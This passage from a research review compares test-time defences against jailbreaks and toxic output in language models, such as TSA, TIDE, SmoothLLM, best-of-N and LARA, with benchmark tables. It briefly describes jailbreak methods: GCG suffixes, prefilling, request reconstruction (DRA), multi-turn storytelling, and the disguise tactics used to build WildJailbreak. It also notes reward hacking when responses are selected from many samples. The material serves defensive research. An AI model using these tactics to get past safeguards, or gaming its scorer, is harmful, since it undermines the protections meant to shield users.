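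Mo and colleagues' results with SmoothLLM on Vicuna are consistent with this. GCG's success rate fell from 92% to 0%, but that of AutoDAN, which writes more readable jailbreaks, fell only from 72% to 66%. The typing errors also lowered Vicuna's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 51.2 to 39.3.

### Changing internal activations

Each layer of a language model turns the embeddings into new vectors, called activations or hidden states. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour such as refusal.

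AdaSteer, one of the defences that Saglam and Kalogerias compared with TSA, takes its safety-related directions from a small calibration set of example prompts. At test time, it adjusts how far to push along those directions for each prompt, but it does not generate a response, score it and try again. If the calibration examples do not resemble the new prompt, the directions may be wrong for it, and AdaSteer has no feedback to correct them.

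In *SAFEINFER* (2025), Banerjee, Layek and colleagues combined steering with a contrast between two models. They showed the model examples of harmful questions with safe answers and recorded the average output of selected attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They summed these averages to form a "safety amplification" vector, which they inserted at one layer whenever the model processed a prompt. They also trained a second model to answer harmful questions, and during generation they lowered the probability of tokens that this model favoured.

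On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the full method cut Llama-2's attack success from 49.1% to 3.6%. The contrast alone cut it to 5.5%, and the vector alone to 23.6%. On TechHazardQA, a set of harmful questions about technology, the vector alone raised Llama-2's attack success slightly, from 43.0% to 45.6%. Most of the protection thus came from changing the token probabilities rather than the activations. The protection also varied considerably between models. On HEx-PHI, the full method lowered Mistral's attack success only from 59.1% to 34.6%.

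### Sampling several responses and keeping the best

In best-of-N, the model generates N complete responses, a scorer rates them, and the user receives the one with the best score. The prompt and the model's calculations stay the same. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to predict how good a response is. It could also be the moderation classifier that TSA uses, and best-of-N would then return the response with the lowest harm score.

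Saglam and Kalogerias write that, to their knowledge, no other test-time defence directly optimises a continuous safety objective. Best-of-N with a harm score arguably does, since it minimises that score over a set of samples. TSA differs in that it produces its candidates by moving the embeddings, so it may reach responses that the model would hardly ever give to the original prompt.

That difference matters when good responses are rare. If each response independently has probability p of being acceptable, the probability that all N are unacceptable is (1 − p)^N. With N = 64, this probability is about 4% when p = 5%, but 94% when p = 0.1%, so even a perfect scorer would usually have no acceptable response to choose.

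A larger N also makes the search more likely to choose a bad answer that the scorer overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. Lin and Zhang (2026) saw this in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* when they increased N from 2 to 48 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising, but the answers' accuracy rose at first and then fell.

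### Guiding the response as the model writes it

Reward-augmented decoding, or RAD, which Deng and Raffel introduced in 2023, applies the scorer during generation. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the general rule behind this group of methods. The new probability of each possible next token is proportional to

(model's own probability) × exp(w × r)

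where r is the reward for the response so far with that token added, and w sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose that one token has a probability of 80% and a reward of −1, while another has 20% and +1. With w = 1, their probabilities become 35% and 65%. The prompt stays the same, but the guidance can build a response that the model would rarely have sampled unaided.

An unfinished response is hard to score. "To make this safely, first" could begin either good advice or instructions for building a bomb. Chittepu and colleagues found that methods of this type did badly on helpfulness when their reward models were trained to rate complete responses, or when they treated every partial response as being as good as the finished one. The strongest token-level method in their tests, CD-Q, trains a separate model to predict the reward that the finished response will receive.

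Lin and Zhang's own method, GGRO, intervenes only where the model is unsure what to write next. It measures this uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Their preferred threshold for safety was 1.5, which, with natural logarithms, corresponds to a choice among four or five equally likely tokens. When H exceeds the threshold, GGRO takes these steps:

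1. It calculates the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens written so far and uses it to pick the token that looks most likely to raise the reward.
2. It inserts this "nudging" token, and the model continues until the next uncertain position.
3. It repeats the process several times from the same position, choosing a new nudging token each time, and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

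GGRO needs a reward model through which it can calculate derivatives, which rules out the OpenAI Moderation API.

Lin and Zhang tested GGRO on HEx-PHI with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The attack exploits the dependence on opening words that Qi and colleagues described. On Llama 3.1 8B, attack success was 54.0% with no defence, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which they paired with a weaker reward model, GGRO lowered attack success only from 67.8% to 59.4%. The 8B model refused 6.0% of harmless prompts with no defence, 0.4% with best-of-64 and 3.6% with GGRO.

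They also ran a control that is missing for TSA, in which they removed the gradient and sampled the candidate segments directly from the model. Attack success was then 38.0%, compared with 26.0% for the full GGRO method in the same experiment. Repeated sampling and selection therefore accounted for about 16 points of the improvement over the undefended model, and the gradient for another 12.

SEA, a 2025 method that Lin and Zhang used for comparison, is closer to TSA in that it repeatedly updates continuous numbers for each prompt. These numbers are the logits of the response, and SEA moves them along the reward model's gradient with some random noise. In Lin and Zhang's test on the 8B model, this lowered attack success to 42.2%, but an AI judge's average rating of its answers to ordinary requests fell from 8.03 to 7.34. They attribute the loss of quality to incoherent text, a risk for any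 method that edits the logits directly.

### Balancing helpfulness against harm

A scorer that considers only harm will be satisfied with an empty answer. One that considers only helpfulness may choose a dangerous answer. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, or LARA, the method that Chittepu and colleagues propose, combines a reward r for helpfulness with a cost c for harm:

combined score = r − λ × c

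A response's score is its reward minus λ times its cost, so a larger λ penalises harm more heavily. Suppose a detailed response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a more cautious one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0. At λ = 0.4, the detailed response scores higher, at 2.2 to 2. At λ = 0.6, the value that Chittepu and colleagues calculated for Llama 3.2 3B, the cautious one scores higher, at 2 to 1.8.

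Developers often set the weight on harm, λ, by hand. LARA instead searches for the lowest λ that keeps the average harm score within a chosen limit, using several sampled responses to each of a small set of calibration prompts. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average harm score never increases as λ rises if the probability of each response is weighted by its combined score, so a binary search can find the right value. Because the limit applies to the average, it can still be met when a few responses are very harmful, if the rest are mild enough.

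LARA supplies only the score, which a developer can use with best-of-N or with token-by-token guidance. Chittepu and colleagues tried both on 1,024 test prompts and scored the results with separate reward and cost models. Best-of-N with the calibrated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety of any test-time method. The token-level methods were less helpful than the model they started from. Safe-RLHF, which builds a similar trade-off into the weights through training, did better than all the test-time methods.

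With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, best-of-N scored about the same whether λ was zero, calibrated or too high. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. A judge that rates both qualities nearly the same can't detect a trade-off between them. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the evidence for calibrating λ depends on which judge one trusts.

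### Filtering, and warning the model

A filter blocks text that looks harmful. Input filters check the prompt before the model answers, and output filters check the response before the user sees it. Llama Guard and WildGuard are language models trained as classifiers for this purpose. A developer could also build an output filter from TSA's parts by generating one response, scoring it, and replacing it with a standard refusal if the score is 0.1 or more. This would keep high-scoring responses from the user without any search, but the user would get no substantive answer in those cases.

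Some filters check for signs of an attack instead of harmful content. A perplexity filter measures how unpredictable a prompt is to a language model, because attack strings like GCG's look like gibberish. In Mo and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, one such filter cut GCG's success from 92% to 0% and had no effect on the other four attacks.

Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, use the filter's findings to warn the model. A guard model first labels the query safe, controversial or unsafe. The system refuses unsafe queries. For the others, it puts a short report with the label and the type of risk before the query and passes both to the protected model to answer. A slower version replaces the guard with an AI agent that can run several checks, such as searching for known jailbreak phrases, before writing its report. The guard's reports average about 28 tokens, while the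 agent's average roughly 190 or 300, depending on the model it uses.

They tested both versions on several models with five types of attack. Against DRA, which disguises a harmful request and gets the model to reconstruct it, the success rate on Qwen3-Thinking fell from 98% to 67% with the guard and to 1% with the DeepSeek-based agent. A multi-turn storytelling attack was harder to stop, and its success rate fell from 100% to 69% with the guard and to 54% with the agent. These figures combine blocked queries with queries that received a report, so they do not show how much the reports add to ordinary filtering. All the test prompts were attacks, so the tests did not measure how often the system would refuse harmless requests.

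The attack success rates can also overstate harm, because Xu and colleagues count any response without a recognised refusal or safety phrase as a success. On Qwen3-Thinking, an attack that uses fake citations succeeded 82% of the time by this measure, but an AI judge gave the same responses an average harm rating of 1.00, the lowest possible on a scale from 1 to 5. The guard cut the success rate to 20%, although the judge had found almost no harm to remove. The two measures agree for DRA, where the average harm rating fell from 3.18 to 1.00 with the agent.

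A mistaken report can mislead the model. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a request for identity-theft methods was presented as part of an educational programme. The guard wrongly labelled it safe, and the model praised the request as ethically sound. The DeepSeek-based agent warned the model of the danger, and the model then responded more cautiously.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the protected model | Preparation | What it optimises for the current prompt |
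|---|---|---|---|
| RPO; prompt adversarial tuning | Text only (gradients of some model during preparation) | Search for a fixed suffix or prefix | Nothing |
| DRO | Input embeddings | Train one soft prompt | Nothing |
| ACD | Input embeddings and logits | Train two soft prompts on 600 pairs | Nothing |
| SmoothLLM | Text only | Choose the amount of noise | Nothing; takes a vote |
| RESTA | Input embeddings | Choose the amount of noise for each model | Nothing; takes a vote |
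| AdaSteer | Activations | Find directions from calibration prompts | Nothing; adjusts the strength of a fixed push |
| SAFEINFER | Activations and token probabilities | Build a safety vector; train a harmful model | Nothing |
| Best-of-N | Text only | Obtain a scorer | Score of the complete response |
| RAD | Token probabilities | Train a reward model | Reward at each token |
| GGRO | Token probabilities | Obtain a reward model that allows derivatives | Reward of each segment |
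| LARA | Depends on the sampling method | Train reward and cost models; calibrate λ | Reward minus λ × cost |
| Safety Context Injection | Text only | Set up a guard model or agent | Nothing; blocks or adds a report |
| Filtering | Text only | Obtain a classifier | Nothing; blocks or allows |
| TSA | Input embeddings | Obtain a moderation classifier; choose step size and noise scale | Harm score of the complete response |

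## How far did harm scores fall in the tests?

TIDE and TSA both greatly lowered most harm scores, but each did clearly worse on one model. TIDE did worse on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the four models in its tests, and TSA on Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of its five.

### TIDE on models without safety training

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on GPT-2 Large (2019) and on the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The hardest prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 sentence fragments. The fragments come from ordinary web text, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026). Saglam and Kalogerias used only the 1,199 in the "challenging" subset, since models rarely give toxic continuations of the others. They also used AttaQ, which has 1,402 questions meant to provoke harmful answers, and BOLD, which has 23,679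 sentence openings on subjects such as religion and gender.

Each model generated three continuations per prompt at temperature 0.1, and Perspective API scored them for toxicity. A prompt counts towards the toxic rate if at least one of its three continuations scores above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias assessed fluency by measuring the text's perplexity under a larger model from the same family. A perplexity of 4 means that the larger model was about as unsure of each token as if choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower perplexity indicates more fluent text. Because the larger model differs between families, readers can use perplexity to compare methods on one model but not to compare one model with another.

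The main baseline was RAD, which uses a reward model to guide the language model token by token. The strength of this guidance is adjustable, and the table uses the setting whose perplexity was closest to TIDE's. All figures are for the challenging fragments.

| Model | Defence | Toxic rate | Mean toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.617 | 0.475 | 3.54 |
| | TIDE | 0.060 | 0.164 | 5.21 |
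| | RAD | 0.098 | 0.150 | 5.19 |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 0.295 | 0.278 | 4.28 |
| | TIDE | 0.003 | 0.122 | 4.20 |
| | RAD | 0.202 | 0.220 | 4.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.588 | 0.458 | 3.36 |
| | TIDE | 0.002 | 0.113 | 4.57 |
| | RAD | 0.121 | 0.161 | 4.31 |
| GPT-2 Large | None | 0.639 | 0.495 | 4.13 |
| | TIDE | 0.003 | 0.122 | 5.53 |
| | RAD | 0.120 | 0.157 | 5.50 |

With Llama, the number of prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from about 740 to 72. With each of the other models, about four or fewer such prompts remained. The text became less fluent on every model except Qwen3, and Llama's perplexity rose by nearly half. Saglam and Kalogerias found that a stricter cosine limit, which keeps the matrix closer to the original prompt, made continuations more fluent but more toxic.

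Saglam and Kalogerias claim that TIDE gives the best overall balance of toxicity and quality in most settings. The comparison with RAD clearly supports this for three of the models. The two methods are much closer on Llama, where TIDE had the lower toxic rate but RAD had the lower mean toxicity at almost the same perplexity. The toxic rate also favours TIDE because TIDE keeps working on a continuation until it scores below 0.5, the threshold that defines the rate. RAD can reduce toxicity further if fluency doesn't matter. At RAD's strongest setting, Llama's toxic rate was 0.010, but its perplexity was 30.

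DeStein, which steers activations, gave GPT-2 a lower mean toxicity than TIDE did (0.087), but its perplexity was 8.72. SASA, which adjusts token probabilities, had almost no effect at its usual settings. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the low temperature, which concentrates so much probability on one token that SASA's adjustments seldom change the choice.

Harm scores started lower on the easier prompt sets. On AttaQ, Llama's toxic rate fell from 0.101 to 0.001 with hardly any loss of fluency. On BOLD, TIDE reduced it from 0.003 to zero.

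Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 misses much of what a model might write, so Saglam and Kalogerias repeated the challenging test at 1.0 with 25 continuations per prompt, using only GPT-2 and Qwen3. With no defence, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 99.1% of the prompts, and Qwen3 did for 63.7%. With TIDE, the rate was zero for both models. With RAD at the strongest setting in this test, the rate was 22.6% for GPT-2 and 49.2% for Qwen3.

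Reaching zero raised perplexity by very different amounts. Qwen3's rose only slightly, from 7.59 to 7.87, but GPT-2's went from 7.66 to 13.98, which is worse than under any RAD or SASA setting in the test. Llama's results at this temperature would have been useful too, since TIDE had performed worst on that model.

### The prompts and settings for TSA

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TSA on five instruction-tuned models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini 4B and Gemma 3 1B. They took their prompts from HarmBench and WildJailbreak because sentence fragments would be a poor test of models trained to respond to requests.

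HarmBench used GPT-4 to condense the acceptable-use policies of major AI companies into a set of guidelines. Requests that would break laws or social norms were then written by hand. HarmBench dropped requests with a plausible innocent purpose and gave priority to those where a language model could help more than a search engine.

To build WildJailbreak, researchers used language models to disguise plain harmful requests. For each request, they picked two to seven tactics at random from a stock of jailbreaks that real users had tried, and told GPT-4 or Mixtral-8×7B to rewrite the request with those tactics. In an invented example, a request for help picking a lock might become a scene from a novel in which an old locksmith teaches his apprentice, with a note that the publisher forbids disclaimers. The researchers then filtered out rewrites that had drifted off topic or carried little risk.

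They also applied the method to harmless requests written by GPT-3.5. The resulting adversarial benign prompts look like jailbreaks but are harmless, so they can show whether a defence reacts to the jailbreak style alone. The full collection has 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts and 78,710 adversarial benign ones. The TSA tests used 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones.

Each model generated three completions per prompt at temperature 0.1, with a limit of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. That is short for a set of instructions, so the classifier would have seen only the start of a longer answer. Saglam and Kalogerias left out error bars, arguing that TSA's effects far exceed any plausible random variation.

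### Results on the harmful prompts

Each cell below gives the figure without a defence and then with TSA, except in the last column, which gives the average number of rounds for the prompts that entered the loop.

| Prompts | Model | Flagged prompts | Mean score | Median score | Maximum score | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (2,000) | GPT-OSS 20B | 17 → 0 | 0.023 → 0.009 | 0.004 → 0.003 | 0.849 → 0.099 | 1.2 |
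| | Qwen3 14B | 165 → 0 | 0.097 → 0.023 | 0.028 → 0.016 | 0.944 → 0.100 | 2.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 218 → 0 | 0.106 → 0.012 | 0.020 → 0.002 | 0.951 → 0.098 | 1.0 |
| | Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 126 → 0 | 0.081 → 0.019 | 0.020 → 0.008 | 0.921 → 0.099 | 1.8 |
| | Gemma 3 1B | 278 → 59 | 0.137 → 0.065 | 0.063 → 0.031 | 0.946 → 0.844 | 5.7 |
| HarmBench (400) | GPT-OSS 20B | 16 → 0 | 0.046 → 0.015 | 0.004 → 0.003 | 0.947 → 0.098 | 1.3 |
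| | Qwen3 14B | 8 → 0 | 0.053 → 0.025 | 0.020 → 0.010 | 0.448 → 0.096 | 1.9 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 17 → 0 | 0.055 → 0.009 | 0.004 → 0.001 | 0.706 → 0.100 | 1.1 |
| | Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 8 → 0 | 0.050 → 0.020 | 0.017 → 0.006 | 0.523 → 0.097 | 1.8 |
| | Gemma 3 1B | 42 → 14 | 0.102 → 0.062 | 0.031 → 0.029 | 0.846 → 0.623 | 6.3 |

Across the five models and both sets, the number of flagged prompts fell from 895 to 73, and all 73 were for Gemma. Saglam and Kalogerias's main claim, that TSA can neutralise every flagged response on standard benchmarks, held for the other four models. Their mean harm scores fell by between 61% and 89% on WildJailbreak and between 53% and 84% on HarmBench. Their maximum scores all ended just below 0.1, the threshold at which TSA stops.

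Most of the evidence comes from Llama, Qwen3 and Phi on WildJailbreak, where TSA removed 509 flags. GPT-OSS had few flags to remove, with 17 flagged prompts out of 2,000. It was also the only model flagged more often on undisguised requests (4% on HarmBench) than on disguised ones (under 1% on WildJailbreak). The other four models were flagged more often on disguised requests. For Qwen3, the rates were 2% on undisguised requests and 8% on disguised ones.

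TSA also lowered the scores of responses that the classifier had not flagged. For GPT-OSS on WildJailbreak, the 2,000 scores fell by a total of at least 26 points, allowing for rounding. No score started above 0.849, so TSA must have lowered at least 31 of them, but the classifier had flagged responses to only 17 prompts. By the same calculation, TSA lowered the scores for at least 26 prompts with Llama on HarmBench, where there were 17 flags.

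Saglam and Kalogerias write that only 218 of the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts triggered the optimisation on Llama. The true number is probably higher, because 218 is exactly the number of flagged prompts, and a response with a score of 0.1 triggers the optimisation whether or not the classifier flags it.

They also say that TSA's effectiveness depends on the quality of a model's safety training and not just its size, citing the fact that Llama needed about one round while the larger Qwen3 needed two. This comparison shows that size isn't decisive. But if the number of flags without a defence is a fair measure of safety training, Llama's was worse than Qwen3's on both sets, and TSA still fixed its responses in about half as many rounds. Gemma fits the claim, since it had the most flags and improved most slowly. Five models are too few to establish the claim, especially when one of them is evidence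 against it.

In a further test on WildJailbreak, Saglam and Kalogerias varied the stopping threshold from 0.01 to 0.5 for Llama and Gemma. Lower thresholds gave lower mean harm scores. With a threshold of 0.01, Llama's mean fell to 0.001, and TSA still needed fewer than two rounds on average. TSA can therefore reach lower scores than those in the table, at least for Llama.

### Why did TSA fail on Gemma 3?

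After TSA, about a fifth of Gemma's flagged responses on WildJailbreak and a third of those on HarmBench were still flagged. The worst of these had a harm score of 0.844. Gemma's prompts that entered the loop took about six rounds on average, compared with one or two for the other models.

Saglam and Kalogerias suspect that the cause is either Gemma's small embeddings or its limited safety training. The TIDE results count against small embeddings. GPT-2 Large has embeddings of 1,280 numbers, hardly more than Gemma 3's 1,152, and TIDE cut its toxic rate from 0.639 to 0.003. Llama has 4,096 numbers per token, the most of the four models in the TIDE tests, and it was left with the highest toxic rate. Steering a 20-token continuation away from insults is easier than getting a chatbot to stop giving harmful instructions, but small embeddings evidently don't prevent this kind of search from working.

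The accuracy of the estimated direction does not seem to be the problem either. HarmBench requests are short, so Gemma's average matrix has only about 21,000 numbers, not counting the chat template. With eight probes, the expected cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.02, nearly three times that for a typical WildJailbreak prompt. Yet a larger share of Gemma's flags remained on HarmBench (14 out of 42) than on WildJailbreak (59 out of 278). The counts are small, but there is no sign in them that a better direction helped.

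Thin safety training is therefore the more plausible explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. One test would be to take a model on which TSA works, such as Llama, weaken its safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful answers, and run TSA again. If the failures appeared while the embeddings stayed the same size, that would show that thin safety training was the cause. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that TSA amplifies the safety training a model already has and cannot fully replace it.

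Some of the failures may also occur because TSA discards its probes. A prompt that never reaches the threshold uses 80 probes, so for some of Gemma's 73 remaining prompts, the loop may have produced an acceptable response and discarded it.

### Three other defences on Llama

Saglam and Kalogerias compared TSA with SmoothLLM, AdaSteer and RESTA on Llama only. They chose Llama because it was the only model tested both in their paper and in the papers on those defences, so they could use published settings with few changes. Llama is also the model on which TSA needed the fewest rounds. Another defence might have done better on Gemma, but they did not run that comparison.

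In the tests, SmoothLLM changed 10% of the characters in each of ten copies of the prompt and used a simple search for stock phrases to decide which responses were safe. AdaSteer got its steering directions from 256 pairs of harmful and benign prompts in WildJailbreak's training data. RESTA's noisy copies voted only on the first ten tokens of the response, and the model then continued from the winning opening. RESTA's noise level was 0.08 instead of the published 0.05, a setting for Llama 2, because 0.08 worked better on Llama 3.1.

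| Prompts | Defence | Flagged prompts | Mean score | Median score | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful (2,000) | None | 218 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.951 |
| | SmoothLLM | 122 | 0.068 | 0.006 | 0.954 |
| | AdaSteer | 85 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 0.947 |
| | RESTA | 199 | 0.098 | 0.010 | 0.944 |
| | TSA | 0 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.098 |
| HarmBench (400) | None | 17 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.706 |
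| | SmoothLLM | 13 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.811 |
| | AdaSteer | 22 | 0.065 | 0.017 | 0.943 |
| | RESTA | 25 | 0.072 | 0.006 | 0.852 |
| | TSA | 0 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.100 |

On WildJailbreak, AdaSteer reduced the number of flagged prompts by 61% compared with no defence, SmoothLLM by 44% and RESTA by 9%. On HarmBench, AdaSteer and RESTA both increased the number.

According to Saglam and Kalogerias, the three defences rely on assumptions that don't hold for these prompts. SmoothLLM and RESTA target fragile attack strings, which are uncommon in both benchmarks, and AdaSteer's calibration examples may not resemble the prompt. AdaSteer's results fit this explanation well, since it did best of the three on WildJailbreak, the source of its calibration examples, and made results worse on HarmBench, whose plain requests look quite different. The explanation works less well for SmoothLLM, which slightly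 lowered the number of flags on HarmBench even though there were no attack strings to break.

The missing error bars matter more for AdaSteer and RESTA than for TSA. Random variation is unlikely to explain TSA's drop from 218 flags to none. But AdaSteer and RESTA differ from the undefended model by only five and eight prompts out of 400, and a second run might narrow or reverse those gaps. Their mean scores also rose, from 0.055 to 0.065 and 0.072, which makes a real deterioration somewhat more likely.

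A larger problem with the comparison is that TSA used feedback from the moderation classifier that also counted the flags, while SmoothLLM, AdaSteer and RESTA had no access to its scores. A fairer comparison would have been with best-of-N, using the moderation classifier as the scorer and the same number of responses as TSA. Even a plain output filter with a cut-off of 0.1 would have matched TSA's zero on Llama and beaten it on Gemma. The table is good evidence that TSA does better than defences that work without feedback, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the embeddings and how much from the feedback.

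### Did TSA interfere with harmless requests?

Harm scores on the 210 adversarial benign prompts were low even without a defence. The classifier flagged Gemma on three prompts, Qwen3 on two, Llama on one and the other two models on none. With TSA, it flagged none for any model. SmoothLLM and RESTA each raised Llama's count from one to two, and AdaSteer raised it to three. These differences are too small to mean much.

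| Model | Mean score | Median score | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.011 → 0.009 | 0.003 → 0.003 | 0.270 → 0.097 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.014 → 0.010 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.253 → 0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 → 0.009 | 0.003 → 0.002 | 0.356 → 0.098 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 0.015 → 0.009 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.205 → 0.098 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.023 → 0.019 | 0.006 → 0.004 | 0.354 → 0.199 |

Gemma was again the exception, with at least one benign prompt that never reached the stopping threshold and finished at 0.199, though the classifier did not flag it. Flags did not consistently match scores for the other models either. Two of Qwen3's prompts had flags although none of its scores exceeded 0.253, while GPT-OSS had a prompt at 0.270 and no flags. Either different thresholds for different categories or averaging over the three completions would explain this.

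Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that TSA leaves a model's behaviour on benign prompts intact. They attribute this to early stopping and to TSA ignoring the user's intent. Early stopping is a persuasive explanation for most prompts. Llama's 210 scores total less than 3.7, so at most 36 of them can have reached 0.1. The limit is highest for Gemma, at 49, so TSA must have left at least three-quarters of the benign prompts alone on every model.

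For the remaining prompts, the harm score doesn't show whether the answers stayed useful. If TSA turned a useful answer into a refusal, the score would fall and the prompt would count as a success. A model that refused all 210 requests would also do well on this measure. Lin and Zhang counted refusals of harmless prompts when they tested GGRO. Counting refusals among the few dozen prompts that TSA altered would show whether users lost useful answers.

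### Replications and newer models

Saglam and Kalogerias produced all these results themselves. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of TIDE or TSA, a revised version of TSA, or tests on models newer than the five above. Saglam and Kalogerias presented TIDE at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

Replicating TSA would not be expensive. The weights of all five models are public, the moderation classifier is free, and Saglam and Kalogerias ran everything on one machine with two graphics cards. The most informative models to add would be other small ones, to see whether Gemma is typical of them, and recent ones trained to give partial, safe answers instead of refusals.

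The closest later work, *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also adapts the defence to each prompt, but uses a small network trained in advance instead of a search at test time. The network takes activations from the model's middle layers and produces defensive embeddings, which the method inserts at a later layer. Unlike TSA, the method therefore needs access to the model's internals. Obidov and colleagues report that it clearly outperforms fixed defensive prompts, particularly on weakly aligned models. If TSA failed on Gemma 3 because the model had little safety training, a trained defence of this kind may suit such models better.

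## What do the mean, the median and the maximum each show?

The mean, the median and the maximum often rank the same models and defences differently. The maximum also means different things in the TSA and TIDE results.

### Two kinds of maximum

The main experiments for both methods use three completions per prompt. For TSA, Saglam and Kalogerias average the three harm scores for each prompt, then report the mean, median and maximum of these averages. TSA's maximum is therefore the average score of the worst prompt. For TIDE, they take the highest of the three toxicity scores for each prompt, then average these over all prompts.

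If hᵢⱼ is the score of completion j for prompt i, the two statistics are

TSA's maximum = the highest value, over all prompts i, of (hᵢ₁ + hᵢ₂ + hᵢ₃) / 3

TIDE's average maximum = the average, over all prompts i, of max(hᵢ₁, hᵢ₂, hᵢ₃)

Here are both calculations for a benchmark with three invented prompts.

| Prompt | Scores of the three completions | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
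| B | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Prompt A counts as 0.31 under TSA's rule and 0.90 under TIDE's. For the whole benchmark, TSA's maximum is 0.40, which comes from prompt B even though prompt A produced the worst completion. TIDE's average maximum is 0.44. Both benchmark figures are below 0.90, the score of the worst single completion.

When TSA's maximum is very high, averaging the three completions makes little difference. Llama's undefended maximum on WildJailbreak was 0.951. Because no score can exceed 1, all three completions for that prompt must have scored at least 0.853, so every response was bad. A low maximum leaves more room for variation. After TSA, the worst prompt for Llama averaged 0.098. Saglam and Kalogerias don't specify whether they optimised each prompt once and then sampled three completions, or ran the optimisation separately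 for each completion. In the first case, one of the three could have scored as high as 0.29. In the second, none could have reached 0.1, since all of Llama's prompts ended below the threshold.

Their description of the statistics could also mean that they found the worst prompt in each of the three trials and averaged those three scores. That figure would be at least as high as the one defined above, but it still wouldn't be the score of the worst completion.

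TIDE's average maximum is a mean, so a few bad prompts have little effect on it. With TIDE, Llama's average maximum on the challenging fragments was only 0.184, even though about 72 of the 1,199 prompts had a continuation that scored above 0.5.

### Expected maximum toxicity

TIDE's statistic comes from earlier research on toxic text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) generated 25 continuations for each prompt and defined two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability, which is nearly the same as TIDE's toxic rate, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, non-toxic prompts had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48.

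They used both because the first reflects how toxic the worst continuation tends to be, and the second reflects how often a prompt leads to toxic text. They also reported the standard deviation of the maximum across prompts, which was 0.22 in this case, so prompts varied widely around the average. Saglam and Kalogerias don't report this standard deviation for TIDE.

*Aya Model* (2024) warns that both measures depend on the number of continuations, k. If each continuation independently has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 14% with k = 3 and 72% with k = 25. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity with no prompt rose from 0.44 over 25 generations to 0.65 over 100. Most of the five models they tested exceeded 0.9 within 1,000 generations.

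A larger sample would usually contain a higher score, so the expected maximum is not a ceiling. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) incorrectly describes it as the "highest possible toxicity score".

For the same reason, TIDE's main results can't be compared with those of studies that use 25 continuations. Saglam and Kalogerias used three, at a temperature so low that the three are often similar. When they switched to 25 continuations at temperature 1.0, the average maximum for undefended GPT-2 Large rose from 0.591 to 0.912, and for Qwen3 from 0.341 to 0.589. Both the temperature and the number of continuations changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

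TIDE's average maximum also rose in that test, from 0.156 to 0.324 on GPT-2 and from 0.144 to 0.233 on Qwen3, while its toxic rate fell from 0.003 to zero on both. On average, the most toxic continuation for each prompt scored higher than before, but none crossed 0.5 any more.

### Why the three statistics differ so much

For a model that either refuses or complies, most responses score close to zero and a few score high. Suppose that a model refuses 95% of prompts, with a score of 0.01 each time, and complies with the other 5%, with a score of 0.80. The three statistics are then

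median = 0.01

mean = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 0.05

maximum = 0.80

If a defence halves the number of prompts the model complies with, the mean falls to 0.03, but the median and the maximum stay the same. The maximum falls only when the defence makes the model refuse every prompt. As long as the model complies with fewer than half the prompts, the median depends entirely on how the classifier scores refusals.

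Without a defence, Llama's scores on HarmBench have a median of 0.004, a mean of 0.055 and a maximum of 0.706. The 400 scores add up to about 22. The lowest 200 are each no higher than about 0.004, so they contribute less than 1 point in total, and the other 200 contribute at least 95% of the sum.

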